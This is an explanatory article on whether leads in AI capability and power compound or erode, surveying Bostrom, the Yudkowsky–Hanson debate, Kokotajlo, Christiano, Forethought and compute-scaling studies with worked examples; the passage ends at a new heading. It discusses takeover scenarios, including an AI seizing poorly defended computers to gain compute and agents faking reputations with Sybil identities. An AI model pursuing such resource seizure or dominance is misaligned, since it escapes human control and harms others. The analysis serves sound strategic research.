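# Do power differences among AI systems compound, and how much depends on compute?

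## What it means for one AI system to gain power over another

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in their abilities and resources, and so do the companies and countries that run them. Researchers in AI strategy and economics disagree about how those differences change over time. The leader might use its lead to pull further ahead, or the follower might copy it and catch up. Much of the disagreement concerns compute, meaning the chips and processing that developers use to train and run AI systems and to test research ideas.

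The current debate owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) considers an AI that improves itself so fast that nobody else keeps up. He calls the extreme outcome a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination. Much smaller advantages are also a form of power. For example, an AI agent that regularly gets the better price when bargaining with another agent has a little power over it.

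An AI system can be ahead of another without having power over it. A leader has power over a follower to the extent that the follower's fortunes depend on the leader's choices. Ability helps a system gain such power, but so do money, legal authority and other people's willingness to cooperate, and a very able system might have none of these.

### Who is ahead of whom

This literature discusses four kinds of party, sometimes in the same paragraph. A running agent is one copy of an AI system working on a task, perhaps with tools and a budget. A model is the trained network, in effect a large file of numbers called parameters, which can run as one agent or many thousands of agents. A developer is a company or laboratory that trains models. A country contains developers, data centres, factories and a government that can regulate all of them.

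A gap between AI systems at one level need not exist at another. Two agents can run the same model and still be unequal because one has more money or processing time. A small gap between models can also become a large gap in the number of agents. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* points out that a developer that has just finished training a model can use the same supercomputer to run many copies of it at once. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, a follower may have the same model as the leader and lack only the chips to run it at the same scale.

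Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an openly speculative essay from a research group, argues that a country could outgrow the rest of the world more easily than a company could. A company is better coordinated and would leak less of its technology to rivals. But it would have to build up more physical capital than everyone else combined before a competitor broke its monopoly on the best AI or its own government stepped in.

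In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Kokotajlo argued that one project might become strong enough to dominate the world even if AI transforms the economy over years rather than days. He reassessed the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where he reported that the researcher Paul Christiano found such a lead plausible for major nations but not for corporations. Kokotajlo answered that small entities often gain control of large ones. He meant that a corporation could capture the US government through technology-assisted lobbying, rather than defeat it in a war.

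### Capability, resources and optimisation power

Capability is what a system can do with a given amount of resources. Resources are the compute, money, data, equipment and access it has to work with. The distinction matters because several arguments depend on one turning into the other. In a capability-wealth loop, for example, a more capable agent earns more, buys more compute and so becomes more capable.

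Optimisation power is the usual term for how effectively a system steers outcomes towards its goals. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) defines it in bits. To calculate it, one ranks all possible outcomes by the system's preferences and finds the fraction that are at least as good as the outcome the system achieved. The smaller that fraction, the harder the target was to hit by chance. Optimisation power is the base-2 logarithm of the fraction's inverse, so a fraction of one in 1,024 gives 10 bits, and one in a million gives about 20.

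The definition is clear but hard to use. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody will be able to calculate the exact figure for most real problems. The figure also depends on a baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of several such measures, has to assume a default distribution over outcomes, such as what would happen if the system did nothing. The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments on Yudkowsky's post that wealth and power also let people reach unlikely goals, so it was unclear how this quantity differed from them. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with the raw number of bits, and that intelligence required efficiency across many domains. Hanson's point still applies to comparisons of power, because a rich agent of mediocre ability can score the same number of bits as a poor but brilliant one, and we can't tell from the score alone which is likely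 to improve.

Bostrom uses the same words for something else. In his account of how fast AI might advance, optimisation power is the design effort applied to improving a system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives his equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

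Early on, human engineers do nearly all the work of improving an AI system. Bostrom's term "crossover" refers to the point at which the system's own work becomes the main source of its further improvement. The guide uses Google to show how far an ordinary company is from this point. Suppose Google makes its search product 10% faster, and its staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching. They save 0.05% of their time, so this feedback makes the next improvement arrive only about 1.0005 times as fast as the last.

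A single number may be too simple a measure of one country's lead over another, because a country can be ahead in one respect and behind in another. A model of two competing economies by RAND, the American policy research institute, has separate gaps for the quality of technology, how intensively each side deploys it, and hardware capacity. Some versions also include a gap in capital.

### What developers use compute for

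Developers use compute to train models, to run copies of them, and to do research experiments. Running copies, which engineers call inference, lets developers serve customers and operate agents. Experiments show them which ideas are worth a full training run.

Experiments use more compute than most people expect. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies' spending on R&D compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models.

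| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. OpenAI spent a separate $1.8 billion on running models for users in 2024, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI.

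If a company trying to catch up can see which ideas worked for the leader, it should be able to skip many experiments and use a larger share of its compute for final runs. MiniMax's share fits that prediction, but Z.ai's does not. The evidence is thin because it covers only three companies, the error bars are wide, and MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without the training of its video models. The figures also measure spending in dollars rather than the number of calculations, and chips tend to sit idle more of the time during experiments than during final runs.

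AI companies don't always own the compute they use. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX rents out part of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, two of its competitors in AI. The same chips may therefore count towards one company's assets, another company's research and the national total of the country where they are located. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI, the best-known developer, used around 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference combined. A country can therefore have a large share of compute even if no single developer there does.

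### Three ways to measure a gap

Suppose one party is ahead of another on some scale, such as compute, income or a measure of capability. The difference is the leader's level minus the follower's, and the ratio is the leader's level divided by the follower's. The time lag is how long the follower takes to reach the leader's current level.

The time lag is the easiest to observe, since it requires only the date when the follower matches the leader, and people who compare models often use it. Epoch AI, for instance, expects frontier capabilities to become widely available in less than a year. A ratio requires a scale on which "twice as much" is meaningful, which dollars and chips have but intelligence may not. One commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked whether a computer that does twice as many calculations is twice as smart, or only smarter by a fixed amount because it can forecast the weather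 a few days further ahead. Nobody has settled this question, so ratios of capability are harder to trust than ratios of compute.

Kokotajlo's 2021 reassessment came about because he had conflated two of these measures. In his toy model, projects discover ideas, and the more ideas a project can use, the faster it finds new ones. If every project keeps its ideas secret, the leader's advantage in ideas grows while its advantage in clock time stays fixed. He compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate up a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but they are still three seconds apart at the top.

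The measures can move in opposite directions. If the leader makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and takes the other 90% from public work that everyone can use, its lead in ideas grows slightly while its lead in time shrinks sharply. Kokotajlo had inferred a lasting lead in years from the growing lead in ideas, but he withdrew the argument.

### A worked example

Two systems start at sizes 1.2 and 1.0. They follow the same growth law and do not trade, copy or fight. The table compares them after eight periods under three different growth laws.

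| Growth per period | Leader | Follower | Difference | Ratio | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.11 | 2.00 periods |
| 0.1 times size | 2.67 | 2.23 | 0.45 | 1.20 | 1.82 periods |
| 0.1 times the square of size | 30 | 5 | 25 | 6.00 | 1.67 periods |

If both systems grow by a fixed 0.1 at each step, the gain is proportionally smaller for the larger system, so the ratio between them falls from 1.2 towards 1. If both grow by the same percentage, the ratio stays at 1.2, even though the difference more than doubles. Kokotajlo's secretive projects grow this way.

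Under the square law, a system's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size. At the start, the leader grows at 12% per period and the follower at 10%. A system's size after *t* periods is Y₀ / (1 − 0.1 × Y₀ × *t*), where Y₀ is its starting size, so after eight periods the leader reaches 1.2 / 0.04 = 30 and the follower 1.0 / 0.2 = 5. Their growth rates are then 300% and 50%. This is compounding in the strict sense, because the ratio between them grows as a result of the lead itself raising the leader's percentage growth rate.

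Forethought applies the same formula to national economies. Under ordinary exponential growth, an American economy eight times the size of Britain's stays eight times the size. If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the bigger economy's share of world output keeps rising, without any hostile act. This result assumes that countries don't trade and that technology doesn't spread between them, and Forethought thinks either could overturn it.

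Bostrom's equation can produce all three laws. If outside engineers apply constant effort to a system of constant recalcitrance, it improves by fixed steps. If the effort comes from the system itself and rises in proportion to its intelligence, growth is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance also falls in inverse proportion to its intelligence, growth follows the square law. Much of the dispute about AI leads is therefore about which of these cases is closest to the truth.

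In each row, the time lag is the same at the end as at the beginning, because the follower follows the same path as the leader a fixed time later. Under the square law, the follower is 1.67 periods behind both when the ratio is 1.2 and when it has grown to 6. A steady lag in months is therefore poor evidence of a steady gap in power, at least while progress is speeding up.

Kokotajlo thinks a 30-year technological lead was probably enough for a decisive strategic advantage during and after the Industrial Revolution. He conjectures that if AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough. The conjecture rests on a historical analogy, but it shows why the value of a month's lead depends on the pace of progress.

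The square law also has an obvious defect, which is that it sends the leader to infinity a third of the way through the ninth period. A study published by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has the same problem when it projects accelerating growth in human history forward. Real growth would hit a limit first, and the fixed lag would then help the follower. If both systems had to stop at 30, the follower would reach that level 1.67 periods after the leader and close the gap. A temporary sixfold lead would matter only if the leader used it before the follower caught up, for instance to seize resources that the follower could not later win back.

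### Three views

Writers hold three broad views of how gaps in power between AI systems develop. The first is that leads grow, because a better system or a richer developer makes the next improvement sooner. The second is that leads shrink, because copying is easier than discovering and methods spread to followers through publication, imitation, hiring, trade and theft. The third is that relative power follows access to compute, so a party with better ideas but too few chips will not stay ahead for long.

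## The case that an early lead grows

People who expect leads in AI to grow think so because designing an AI system takes intelligence, and a better system might supply more of it. Most other inventions don't help their inventor to invent. A company that designs a better kettle, for example, takes about as long as before to design the next one.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in late 2008 about whether an early lead in AI would grow. "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves its own capabilities very quickly. Yudkowsky thought a single system could do this and leave everyone else behind. In *Whither Manufacturing?*, Hanson (2008) argued that Yudkowsky was assuming extreme intelligence in a machine that might be only a week old.

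### Improvement that feeds on itself

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from the debate, Yudkowsky describes a man who buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year and spends the interest. If he rolls the bond over for 50 years, he collects $25,000 in interest. If he instead uses each payment to buy more bonds at the same rate, he earns about $105,000. An AI that works on its own design is like the man who reinvests.

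Reinvestment alone would not widen the ratio between two systems, just as two investors who both earn 5% keep the same ratio of wealth. Yudkowsky expected faster growth than compound interest produces. In *Hard Takeoff* he noted that computing power had grown exponentially while researchers' brains stayed the same. He thought it would be odd if growth stayed exponential once the improving computers did the research.

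Suppose chips double in speed every 18 months, and the researchers who design them start to run on the latest chips. The first doubling takes 18 months, the second nine, the third four and a half, and the infinite series of doublings would finish in three years. Yudkowsky accepted that physical limits would keep progress from reaching infinity, but thought they would make little difference if they lay far above the human brain.

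Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form. In his equation, a system's rate of improvement is the optimisation power applied to it divided by its recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement. A system that works on itself adds its own effort to the optimisation power, but this is not enough to make a lead compound. Suppose outside engineers contribute 10 units of effort, the system contributes as many units as it has intelligence, and recalcitrance stays at 100. A system with an intelligence of 10 then improves by 0.2 per period, or 2%, while a system with an intelligence of 100 improves by 1.1, or only 1.1%. For the leader to grow by a higher percentage, recalcitrance has to fall as the system improves, or total effort has to rise faster than the system's intelligence.

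Bostrom gave reasons to expect low recalcitrance, meaning that AI would be easy to improve once it reached human level. A new human-level AI might run on far more hardware than it started with, or learn a great deal by reading the internet at high speed. Some members of the reading group behind *Superintelligence 6* were unconvinced, because developers would probably have used these easy gains on the way to human level. One member replied that a human-level AI could earn or steal resources that were out of reach before, though he admitted that this would matter more to a small team than to a large government project. Language models support the objection about internet reading, since they learn from internet text long before they can do research.

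The speed of the change matters as much as its cause. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. If the leader's takeoff lasts a week, it ends before a follower six months behind has begun its own.

### The reactor and the rented computers

Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* compares self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. The physicists tracked k, the average number of further atoms that each splitting atom causes to split. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57. With layer 57 in place, k was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes.

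For an AI, k would be the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. If k is below 1, one improvement leads to 1 / (1 − k) improvements in total, counting itself. That is 10 if k is 0.9 and 100 if k is 0.99. If k is 1 or above, the improvements continue without end. Two AI systems of nearly equal ability could therefore end up with very different abilities if k has reached 1 for only one of them.

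One reader objected that Fermi had a theory precise enough to predict the layer at which the reactor would go critical, and Yudkowsky had nothing comparable. Yudkowsky himself called the analogy inexact. A reactor repeats the same event, whereas an AI must find a new improvement each time, and in *Hard Takeoff* he doubted that anyone could predict the path mathematically. Economists have since tried to estimate a related quantity, the returns to software research (r), which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

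Yudkowsky also thought that a sudden gain in compute could push a slow system over the threshold. He imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need 50 years to make its planned changes to itself. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or offers a service in such demand that it can rent a huge amount of computing power and use only half of it to cover the cost. Even if ten thousand times as much computing power makes the AI only ten times as fast, the changes take five years instead of 50. Every later improvement to its code also runs on all the new hardware, and so has a larger effect.

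An early lead won't last if everyone else can copy the improvements behind it. Yudkowsky argued in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* that AI programs differed so much in design that they could share raw data but not what they had learned from it. He thought an AI could change its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to a system with a different design. He allowed that systems with the same design might be able to share more.

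This part of the argument has become less convincing over time. Developers copy each other's methods even when their systems don't exchange code. Forethought gives the example of OpenAI's o1, a model that improves its answers by reasoning for longer. OpenAI's announcement, which included a graph of performance against computing effort, was enough to make such systems much easier to reproduce. A developer that sells access to its model also makes it possible for rivals to train their own models on its outputs, a method called distillation.

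Yudkowsky named outcomes that would count against his view. In one, programmers push an AI smoothly up to human level and somewhat beyond, and it keeps improving at a steady pace without ever gaining insight into its own workings.

### A head start when progress speeds up

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a project, such as a company's or a government's, could have a lead of a few months that becomes more valuable as progress speeds up, even without a sudden leap by one machine. He argued that rivals would not catch up first because the leader can hoard its own discoveries while it reads everything that others publish. The followers could pool their work, but to deny it to the leader they would have to keep secrets across a large part of the world economy. Kokotajlo thought that one corporation can keep its secrets, with difficulty, but that a large and varied coalition will always contain someone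 who leaks or sells them.

Theft could still close the gap, but Kokotajlo did not expect spying to speed up as much as research. Spies need time to rise through an organisation, however good their equipment is. If a rival takes a year to steal a design, the design is one year out of date when it arrives. If research moves ten times as fast as it does today, that same year puts the design behind by what would now take ten years of research.

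A project that hoards its technology earns nothing from it, and Christiano objected that projects which sell theirs would outspend it. Kokotajlo replied that investors can support a loss-making project for years, as DeepMind's parent company was doing at the time. He conceded that this gets harder in an economy growing very fast, where a backer who could fund the leading project one year may be relatively poor a few years later. A government could avoid this problem by taxing the whole AI industry and spending the money on one secret project, whose budget would then rise with the industry. A company might also make money from its technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine.

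Kokotajlo's later correction about public ideas narrows the argument. To keep its lead, measured in time, a project would have to do most of the important research itself and in secret, which is much rarer than simply being ahead.

### One country against the rest of the world

Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought applies the case to national economies. He uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI that can automate physical labour as well as thinking. With AGI, a country can turn output into more labour, which produces more output. Davidson expects this feedback to make growth accelerate, although he acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. If he is right, the largest economy could eventually produce more than 99% of world output.

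The square law from the worked example of two growing systems shows how much growth this would take. The table splits the world into a leader and everyone else, with no trade or copying between them.

| Leader's share at the start | Growth in its output by the time it has 99% | Growth in everyone else's output |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2,401-fold | 25-fold |
| 55% | 441-fold | 5.4-fold |
| 70% | 74-fold | 1.7-fold |

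A leader with a bare majority can in theory come to dominate, but only after its output doubles more than eleven times. Economies have recently doubled about every 30 years. Davidson accepts that his argument requires output to eventually double every couple of years, and he thinks the most advanced technology possible might allow it to double in weeks.

Trade is the first of the four objections Davidson considers. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output at the start. The United States and its allies already produce more than half. He thinks the United States could get there on its own through its lead in AI, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about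 70%. (This figure works if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from one third to eight thirds, since a 25% share can't itself rise eightfold.)

No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would reduce output. For example, Americans would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chip-making machines. Davidson answers that if every country's output fell to a third, the leader would keep its majority. Output that doubles every year or faster would also recover soon. But Davidson assumes that the damage would be even, and a leader that lacks one essential machine might lose much more than its rivals.

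Davidson also considers whether a bloc's members would fear setting a precedent that could be used against them. If 51 people out of 100 band together and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the other 25. He thinks a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a single country has a government to stop part of it from breaking away.

Davidson finds the objection about diffusion fairly convincing. Followers can copy technologies that the leader has to discover, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States in the 20th century. He also expects AI companies to spread the technology themselves. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American companies would compete to sell AI abroad. Their AI might, for example, tell German workers how to build better robots in German factories, and the new machines would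 then be in Germany. An American ban on such sales would reduce the companies' revenue, and they might lose customers to Chinese competitors.

He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated political effort to block diffusion. He thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

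Space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy falls on the Earth, so nearly all of it is available only in space. A country with 90% of world output might use its lead to take 90% of the solar system's resources. Followers should catch up technologically once the leader reaches the limits of technology, but that would not give them those resources. Davidson leaves open whether a country could take a larger share of the resources than its share of world output.

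Davidson gives a single company much worse odds. Suppose a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of factories and machines and has nine months before a rival appears. If this capital doubles every month, it grows to $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Davidson would bet against such fast growth because he expects a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI. He later added that faster doubling becomes more plausible if AI software improves explosively first.

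### Agents that earn money and buy compute

Yudkowsky's AI that rents computers with its earnings is an early example of the capability-wealth loop. A more recent version involves ordinary agents that buy, sell and negotiate for people. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect a large economy of such agents to emerge without anyone planning it. They cite an early bargaining experiment in which more capable agents got better deals for their users. Agents can deal with each other far more often than people can, so small advantages might add up quickly. If one user gains 1% more than another on every deal and stakes everything on the next, she has twice the other's wealth after 70 deals, which might take people years but their agents only an afternoon.

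Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) complete the loop in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government. In their account, agents spend their earnings on computing power. They credit the idea to Tomašev and colleagues, but in that earlier account the better deals benefit the users, so the loop closes only if users choose to spend their gains on better agents. An agent that held its own money could reinvest all of it.

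Money buys some capability. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) notes that more capable models usually cost more per token (a short piece of text) and that harder tasks use more tokens. But only a developer can use its earnings to build a better model. An ordinary user can buy access to the best model on sale, as can anyone else who can afford it, and beyond that her money buys more processing and better tools.

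*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a cycle in which better AI raises output, output pays for compute, and compute improves the AI. The same equations can describe a national economy or the revenue of one AI company, but the cycle is easier to see in companies. A single company can also buy more chips without pushing up their price much. The paper calls these effects in companies "self-evidently already occurring". AI companies clearly spend revenue on chips, but this does not establish that the cycle sustains itself or that the richest company gains most from it.

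Tomašev and colleagues suggest one way to weaken the loop among agents. Every user would receive the same amount of a special currency, which their agents would use to bid for computing power, data and other shared resources. This would remove the advantage of wealth, but they admit that a more capable agent might still bid more cleverly or make better use of what it wins.

### Agents that capture the platform

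Agents that trade with strangers depend on shared infrastructure, such as marketplaces, tool directories and reputation scores. Reid and colleagues call this infrastructure the substrate. They call it substrate capture when a few agents gain so much influence over the substrate that the influence itself protects their position.

Reputation is the clearest case. An agent with a high score attracts more business, which brings more ratings and keeps it at the top. A newcomer that does better work can't easily prove it without customers. An agent could also turn money into power without becoming more capable, by buying a reputation or by faking one with many registered identities that praise each other (a Sybil attack).

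Agents can only capture infrastructure they can change, and they have begun to change some of it. Reid and colleagues cite research by the UK's AI Security Institute on the tools agents connect to, where signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. They also cite Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. This is weak evidence of fraud, since one person may run many agents for honest reasons, but it shows that the number of accounts is a poor guide to the number of independent parties. Reid and colleagues say that nobody has yet observed agents capturing infrastructure at scale. If it happened, operators could intervene, for example by capping or resetting reputation scores.

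### What each loop needs

The table lists the main links in each loop and whether anyone has observed them.

| Loop | Link | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement (one AI system) | Each improvement makes at least one more of the same size possible | Argued |
| | The gains stay with the system that made them | Argued; copying between developers counts against it |
| Head start (one project) | A month's lead is worth more when progress is faster | Argued from history |
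| | The leader keeps its discoveries secret and can still pay its bills | Observed for a few years at a time; argued for longer |
| National growth | Larger economies grow faster after AGI | Argued |
| | The leader starts with over half of world output | Observed for the US and its allies together; argued for one country |
| | The leader blocks diffusion | Observed in part, as export controls on chips; otherwise argued |
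| Capability-wealth (agents and their owners) | More capable agents get better deals | Observed in experiments |
| | Money buys capability | Observed, up to the best model on sale |
| | The gains go back into compute | Observed for AI companies; argued for agents |
| Substrate capture (groups of agents) | Agents change the infrastructure that others use | Observed on a small scale |
| | A high reputation outlasts good work | Argued |

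A loop can work at every step and still produce only a small lead. Suppose an agent becomes 10% more capable and its income rises by 10%. Its owner spends the increase on 10% more compute, which makes the agent another 2% more capable. The next round adds 0.4%, the one after that 0.08%, and the total gain levels off at about 12.5%. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so in Yudkowsky's terms k is 0.2. For the lead to keep growing without leveling off, 10% more compute would have to make the agent at least 10% more capable in every round.

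## The case that leads erode

A lead can shrink because followers copy the leader's methods, because extra compute improves the leader's models less and less, or because weaker parties act together against the leader. Hanson and Christiano rely mainly on copying and trade, and their arguments are about single companies or laboratories that make up a small part of the world economy. The argument from diminishing returns compares the models that rich and poor developers can train. Coalitions could form among countries, companies or even agents.

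### Many small innovations

Hanson's objection to a runaway AI begins with the size of the project that builds it. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces a short version from one of Hanson's books. The scenario Hanson rejects, which he thinks sounds like the plot of a comic book, starts with a small team finding one powerful change to the design of its AI. That change quickly leads to others, and within days or months the team and its AI are better at innovation or theft than the rest of the world combined.

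He expects progress to come from many small improvements. He wrote that high-level design had made only a modest difference to AI systems in 60 years of research, and that few research advances come from a handful of geniuses. He compares brains to cities and economies, which work well because they contain many useful details. In another essay, he imagines someone in the year 1000 who hears that industry is coming and pictures a blacksmith creating an industry by himself.

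Suppose the world makes 100 useful improvements to AI each month, and one project makes one of them. If the project keeps its own improvement secret and uses everyone else's, it gains 100 a month and its rivals gain 99. If its AI then makes it five times as productive, it gains 104 a month, only about 5% more than its rivals' 99. A project has to make a large share of all improvements before secrecy gives it much of a lead.

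Hanson also thinks the steadiness of economic growth supports his view. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to one of his essays, quotes his explanation that innovations are "typically tiny compared to the world economy". If single inventions often moved the whole economy, its growth rate would vary more than it does. But a project could gain a large lead over its rivals in AI without visibly affecting world output, at least at first.

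Hanson gives each claim in the passage from his book only a few words. One reader of Muehlhauser's post complained that the works Hanson cites don't support him nearly as strongly as he suggests, and Muehlhauser agreed. The claim about design also looks weaker now. A year after the book came out, Google researchers introduced the transformer, a design that lets developers train language models much more efficiently on many chips at once. But Google published the design, so this large innovation spread as freely as a small one would have.

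Hanson (2023), in *What are reasonable AI fears*, argues that a runaway AI would require an advance that is unusually large, improves abilities across the board and stays secret within one project for a long time. He considers each condition rare, and he puts the whole scenario, in which the AI's goals also change without its owners noticing, at much less than 1%. If each of the three conditions had an independent one-in-ten chance, all three would hold one time in a thousand. They may not be independent, though, because a project with an unusually large and general advance has more reason to hide it.

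AI systems might also share what they learn. Yudkowsky had argued that their designs would differ too much for this. In *Shared AI Wins*, a post from his debate with Hanson, Hanson answered that if sharing is hard, groups of systems that make it easier will innovate faster than a system working alone. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later assessment of the debate, partly supports Hanson. Developers routinely reuse what one network has learned in a new application, and they can merge two image-generating models with a common origin by averaging their parameters. One commenter doubted that averaging works for other kinds of model.

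### Gradual progress and trade

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that working out how to build a slightly worse version of something is easier than building the thing itself, so somebody should have a slightly worse AGI before anybody has a full one. If the worse system is almost as useful, it will already have transformed the economy and the world's armies when the better one arrives. The developer of the better system then faces rivals who already have something close to it.

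Christiano turned this into a prediction that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% today, so his "slow takeoff" is slow only relative to an AI that takes over in days. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of their later debate, reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

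Yudkowsky replies in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of his comments on the essay and the conversation that followed. He accepts that a slightly worse system will always have come first, but denies that its effect must have been only slightly smaller. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, added little to earlier AI techniques but still broke the trend in playing strength. He also knows of no earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and reached 10% of Amazon's value. Outside obstacles can also make the effect of an improvement uneven. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if approval and manufacturing take most of the time.

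Much of the disagreement is about why chimpanzees have far less than 10% of our effect on the world, even though their brains closely resemble ours. Christiano argues that a sudden jump in usefulness between the two species is unsurprising because evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies try to make AI useful. Yudkowsky replies that the jump still happened, so a small change in design can bring a large gain in general ability. Hanson argues that humans beat other primates mainly by sharing culture. On his account, a modest difference in brains could have let people start to accumulate each other's discoveries, and the large gains then came from the sharing.

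Gradual progress alone would not stop one company from being ahead at every step. Christiano's case also depends on trade, because companies that sell their technology can outspend one that hoards it. In his view, a company with technology good enough to dominate the world could do so through ordinary sales. He also pointed out that if compute decides the outcome, a project with more compute than all its competitors combined would already account for a large fraction of the world's spending.

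Today's projects are a long way from that. OpenAI's $5 billion of research compute in 2024 was about one part in 20,000 of world output, and that share would have to double more than 13 times to reach a half. But a project doesn't need half of world output to get ahead of other AI developers. Christiano's argument is therefore a reason to doubt that one company will dominate everyone, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a company can stay somewhat ahead of its closest rivals.

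### How fast ideas leak

Kokotajlo replied, as in his case for growing leads, that a project could hoard its discoveries while it lived on outside funding, and that spying would speed up less than research. Hiring would also speed up less, because a new employee needs months to move and settle in even if AI systems are making discoveries every day.

Other kinds of copying could keep up. A follower can read a published method on the day it appears, use its own AI to help it understand a leaked design, and begin distilling a new model as soon as the leader sells access to it. The leader could block distillation by keeping its best model for its own research, but it would then lose the revenue from selling access.

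If research speeds up for everyone, a leading developer also has to keep more and more ideas secret to maintain the same lead time. Ideas that rivals would need three years to rediscover at today's pace would take them less than four months if they all worked ten times as fast.

Kokotajlo allowed an exception in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* for research that is very unevenly spread. He thought that doing about 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give one corporation a decisive strategic advantage. The 30% is his guess, but it gives a rough idea of how concentrated research would have to be for the argument from diffusion to fail. That argument works best when no project does more than a few percent of the research.

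### Diminishing returns to compute

A lead may erode even if the leader can always outspend the follower. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that cheap models, which they call "meek", would eventually be nearly as capable as the leader's, even if the leader's budget grew exponentially and the follower's stayed fixed.

Their measure is training loss, which records how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text, so a lower loss is better. They take their formula from earlier work on how loss falls with compute:

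L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here L is the loss and C is the number of calculations used in training. The 1.7 is the loss that would remain with any amount of compute, since nobody can predict human writing perfectly. Doubling C cuts the rest, the avoidable loss, by about 10%, so each doubling removes less than the one before.

Both developers start with $1,000, which buys about 10^20 calculations and gives a loss of 2.55. Hardware then gives them 1.4 times as many calculations per dollar each year, and better algorithms make each calculation worth 2.8 times as much. These gains reach both developers. The leader also multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year, while the follower still spends $1,000. The follower's effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year and the leader's about 14-fold. After *t* years, the gap in loss is:

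0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155*t*) − 14^(−0.155*t*))

The leader removes about 34% of its remaining avoidable loss each year and the follower about 19%. The leader pulls ahead at first, but it soon has little left to remove, while the follower keeps improving.

| Years from the start | Leader's spending as a multiple of the follower's | Leader's loss | Follower's loss | Gap in loss | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
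| 0 | 1 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.3 | 67 | 1.92 | 2.12 | 0.20 | 3.1 years |
| 5 | 580 | 1.81 | 1.99 | 0.18 | 4.7 years |
| 10 | 336,000 | 1.71 | 1.80 | 0.09 | 9.3 years |

In Gundlach and colleagues' analysis, the gap peaks about 3.3 years after the time when the follower's budget was enough for a leading model. For a budget of $1,000, that time was 2017. Using an older estimate of how loss falls with compute, with an exponent of 0.057 instead of 0.155, would delay the peak to about ten years.

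The time lag never stops growing. In year ten, the follower is 9.3 years away from the level the leader has already reached, and the leader's avoidable loss is about a seventh of the follower's. Only the absolute gap in loss shrinks, so the argument that leads erode depends on whether that gap is what matters in practice.

The convergence also depends on diffusion, because the calculation assumes that the follower receives every improvement in algorithms without having to develop it. If the follower got the better hardware but none of the better algorithms, the same formula would give a gap of about 0.49 after ten years, more than five times as large. A leader that could keep its algorithms secret would therefore prevent most of the convergence. So diminishing returns help mainly followers that can already copy the leader's algorithms, rather than giving followers a separate way to catch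 up.

### From training loss to ability

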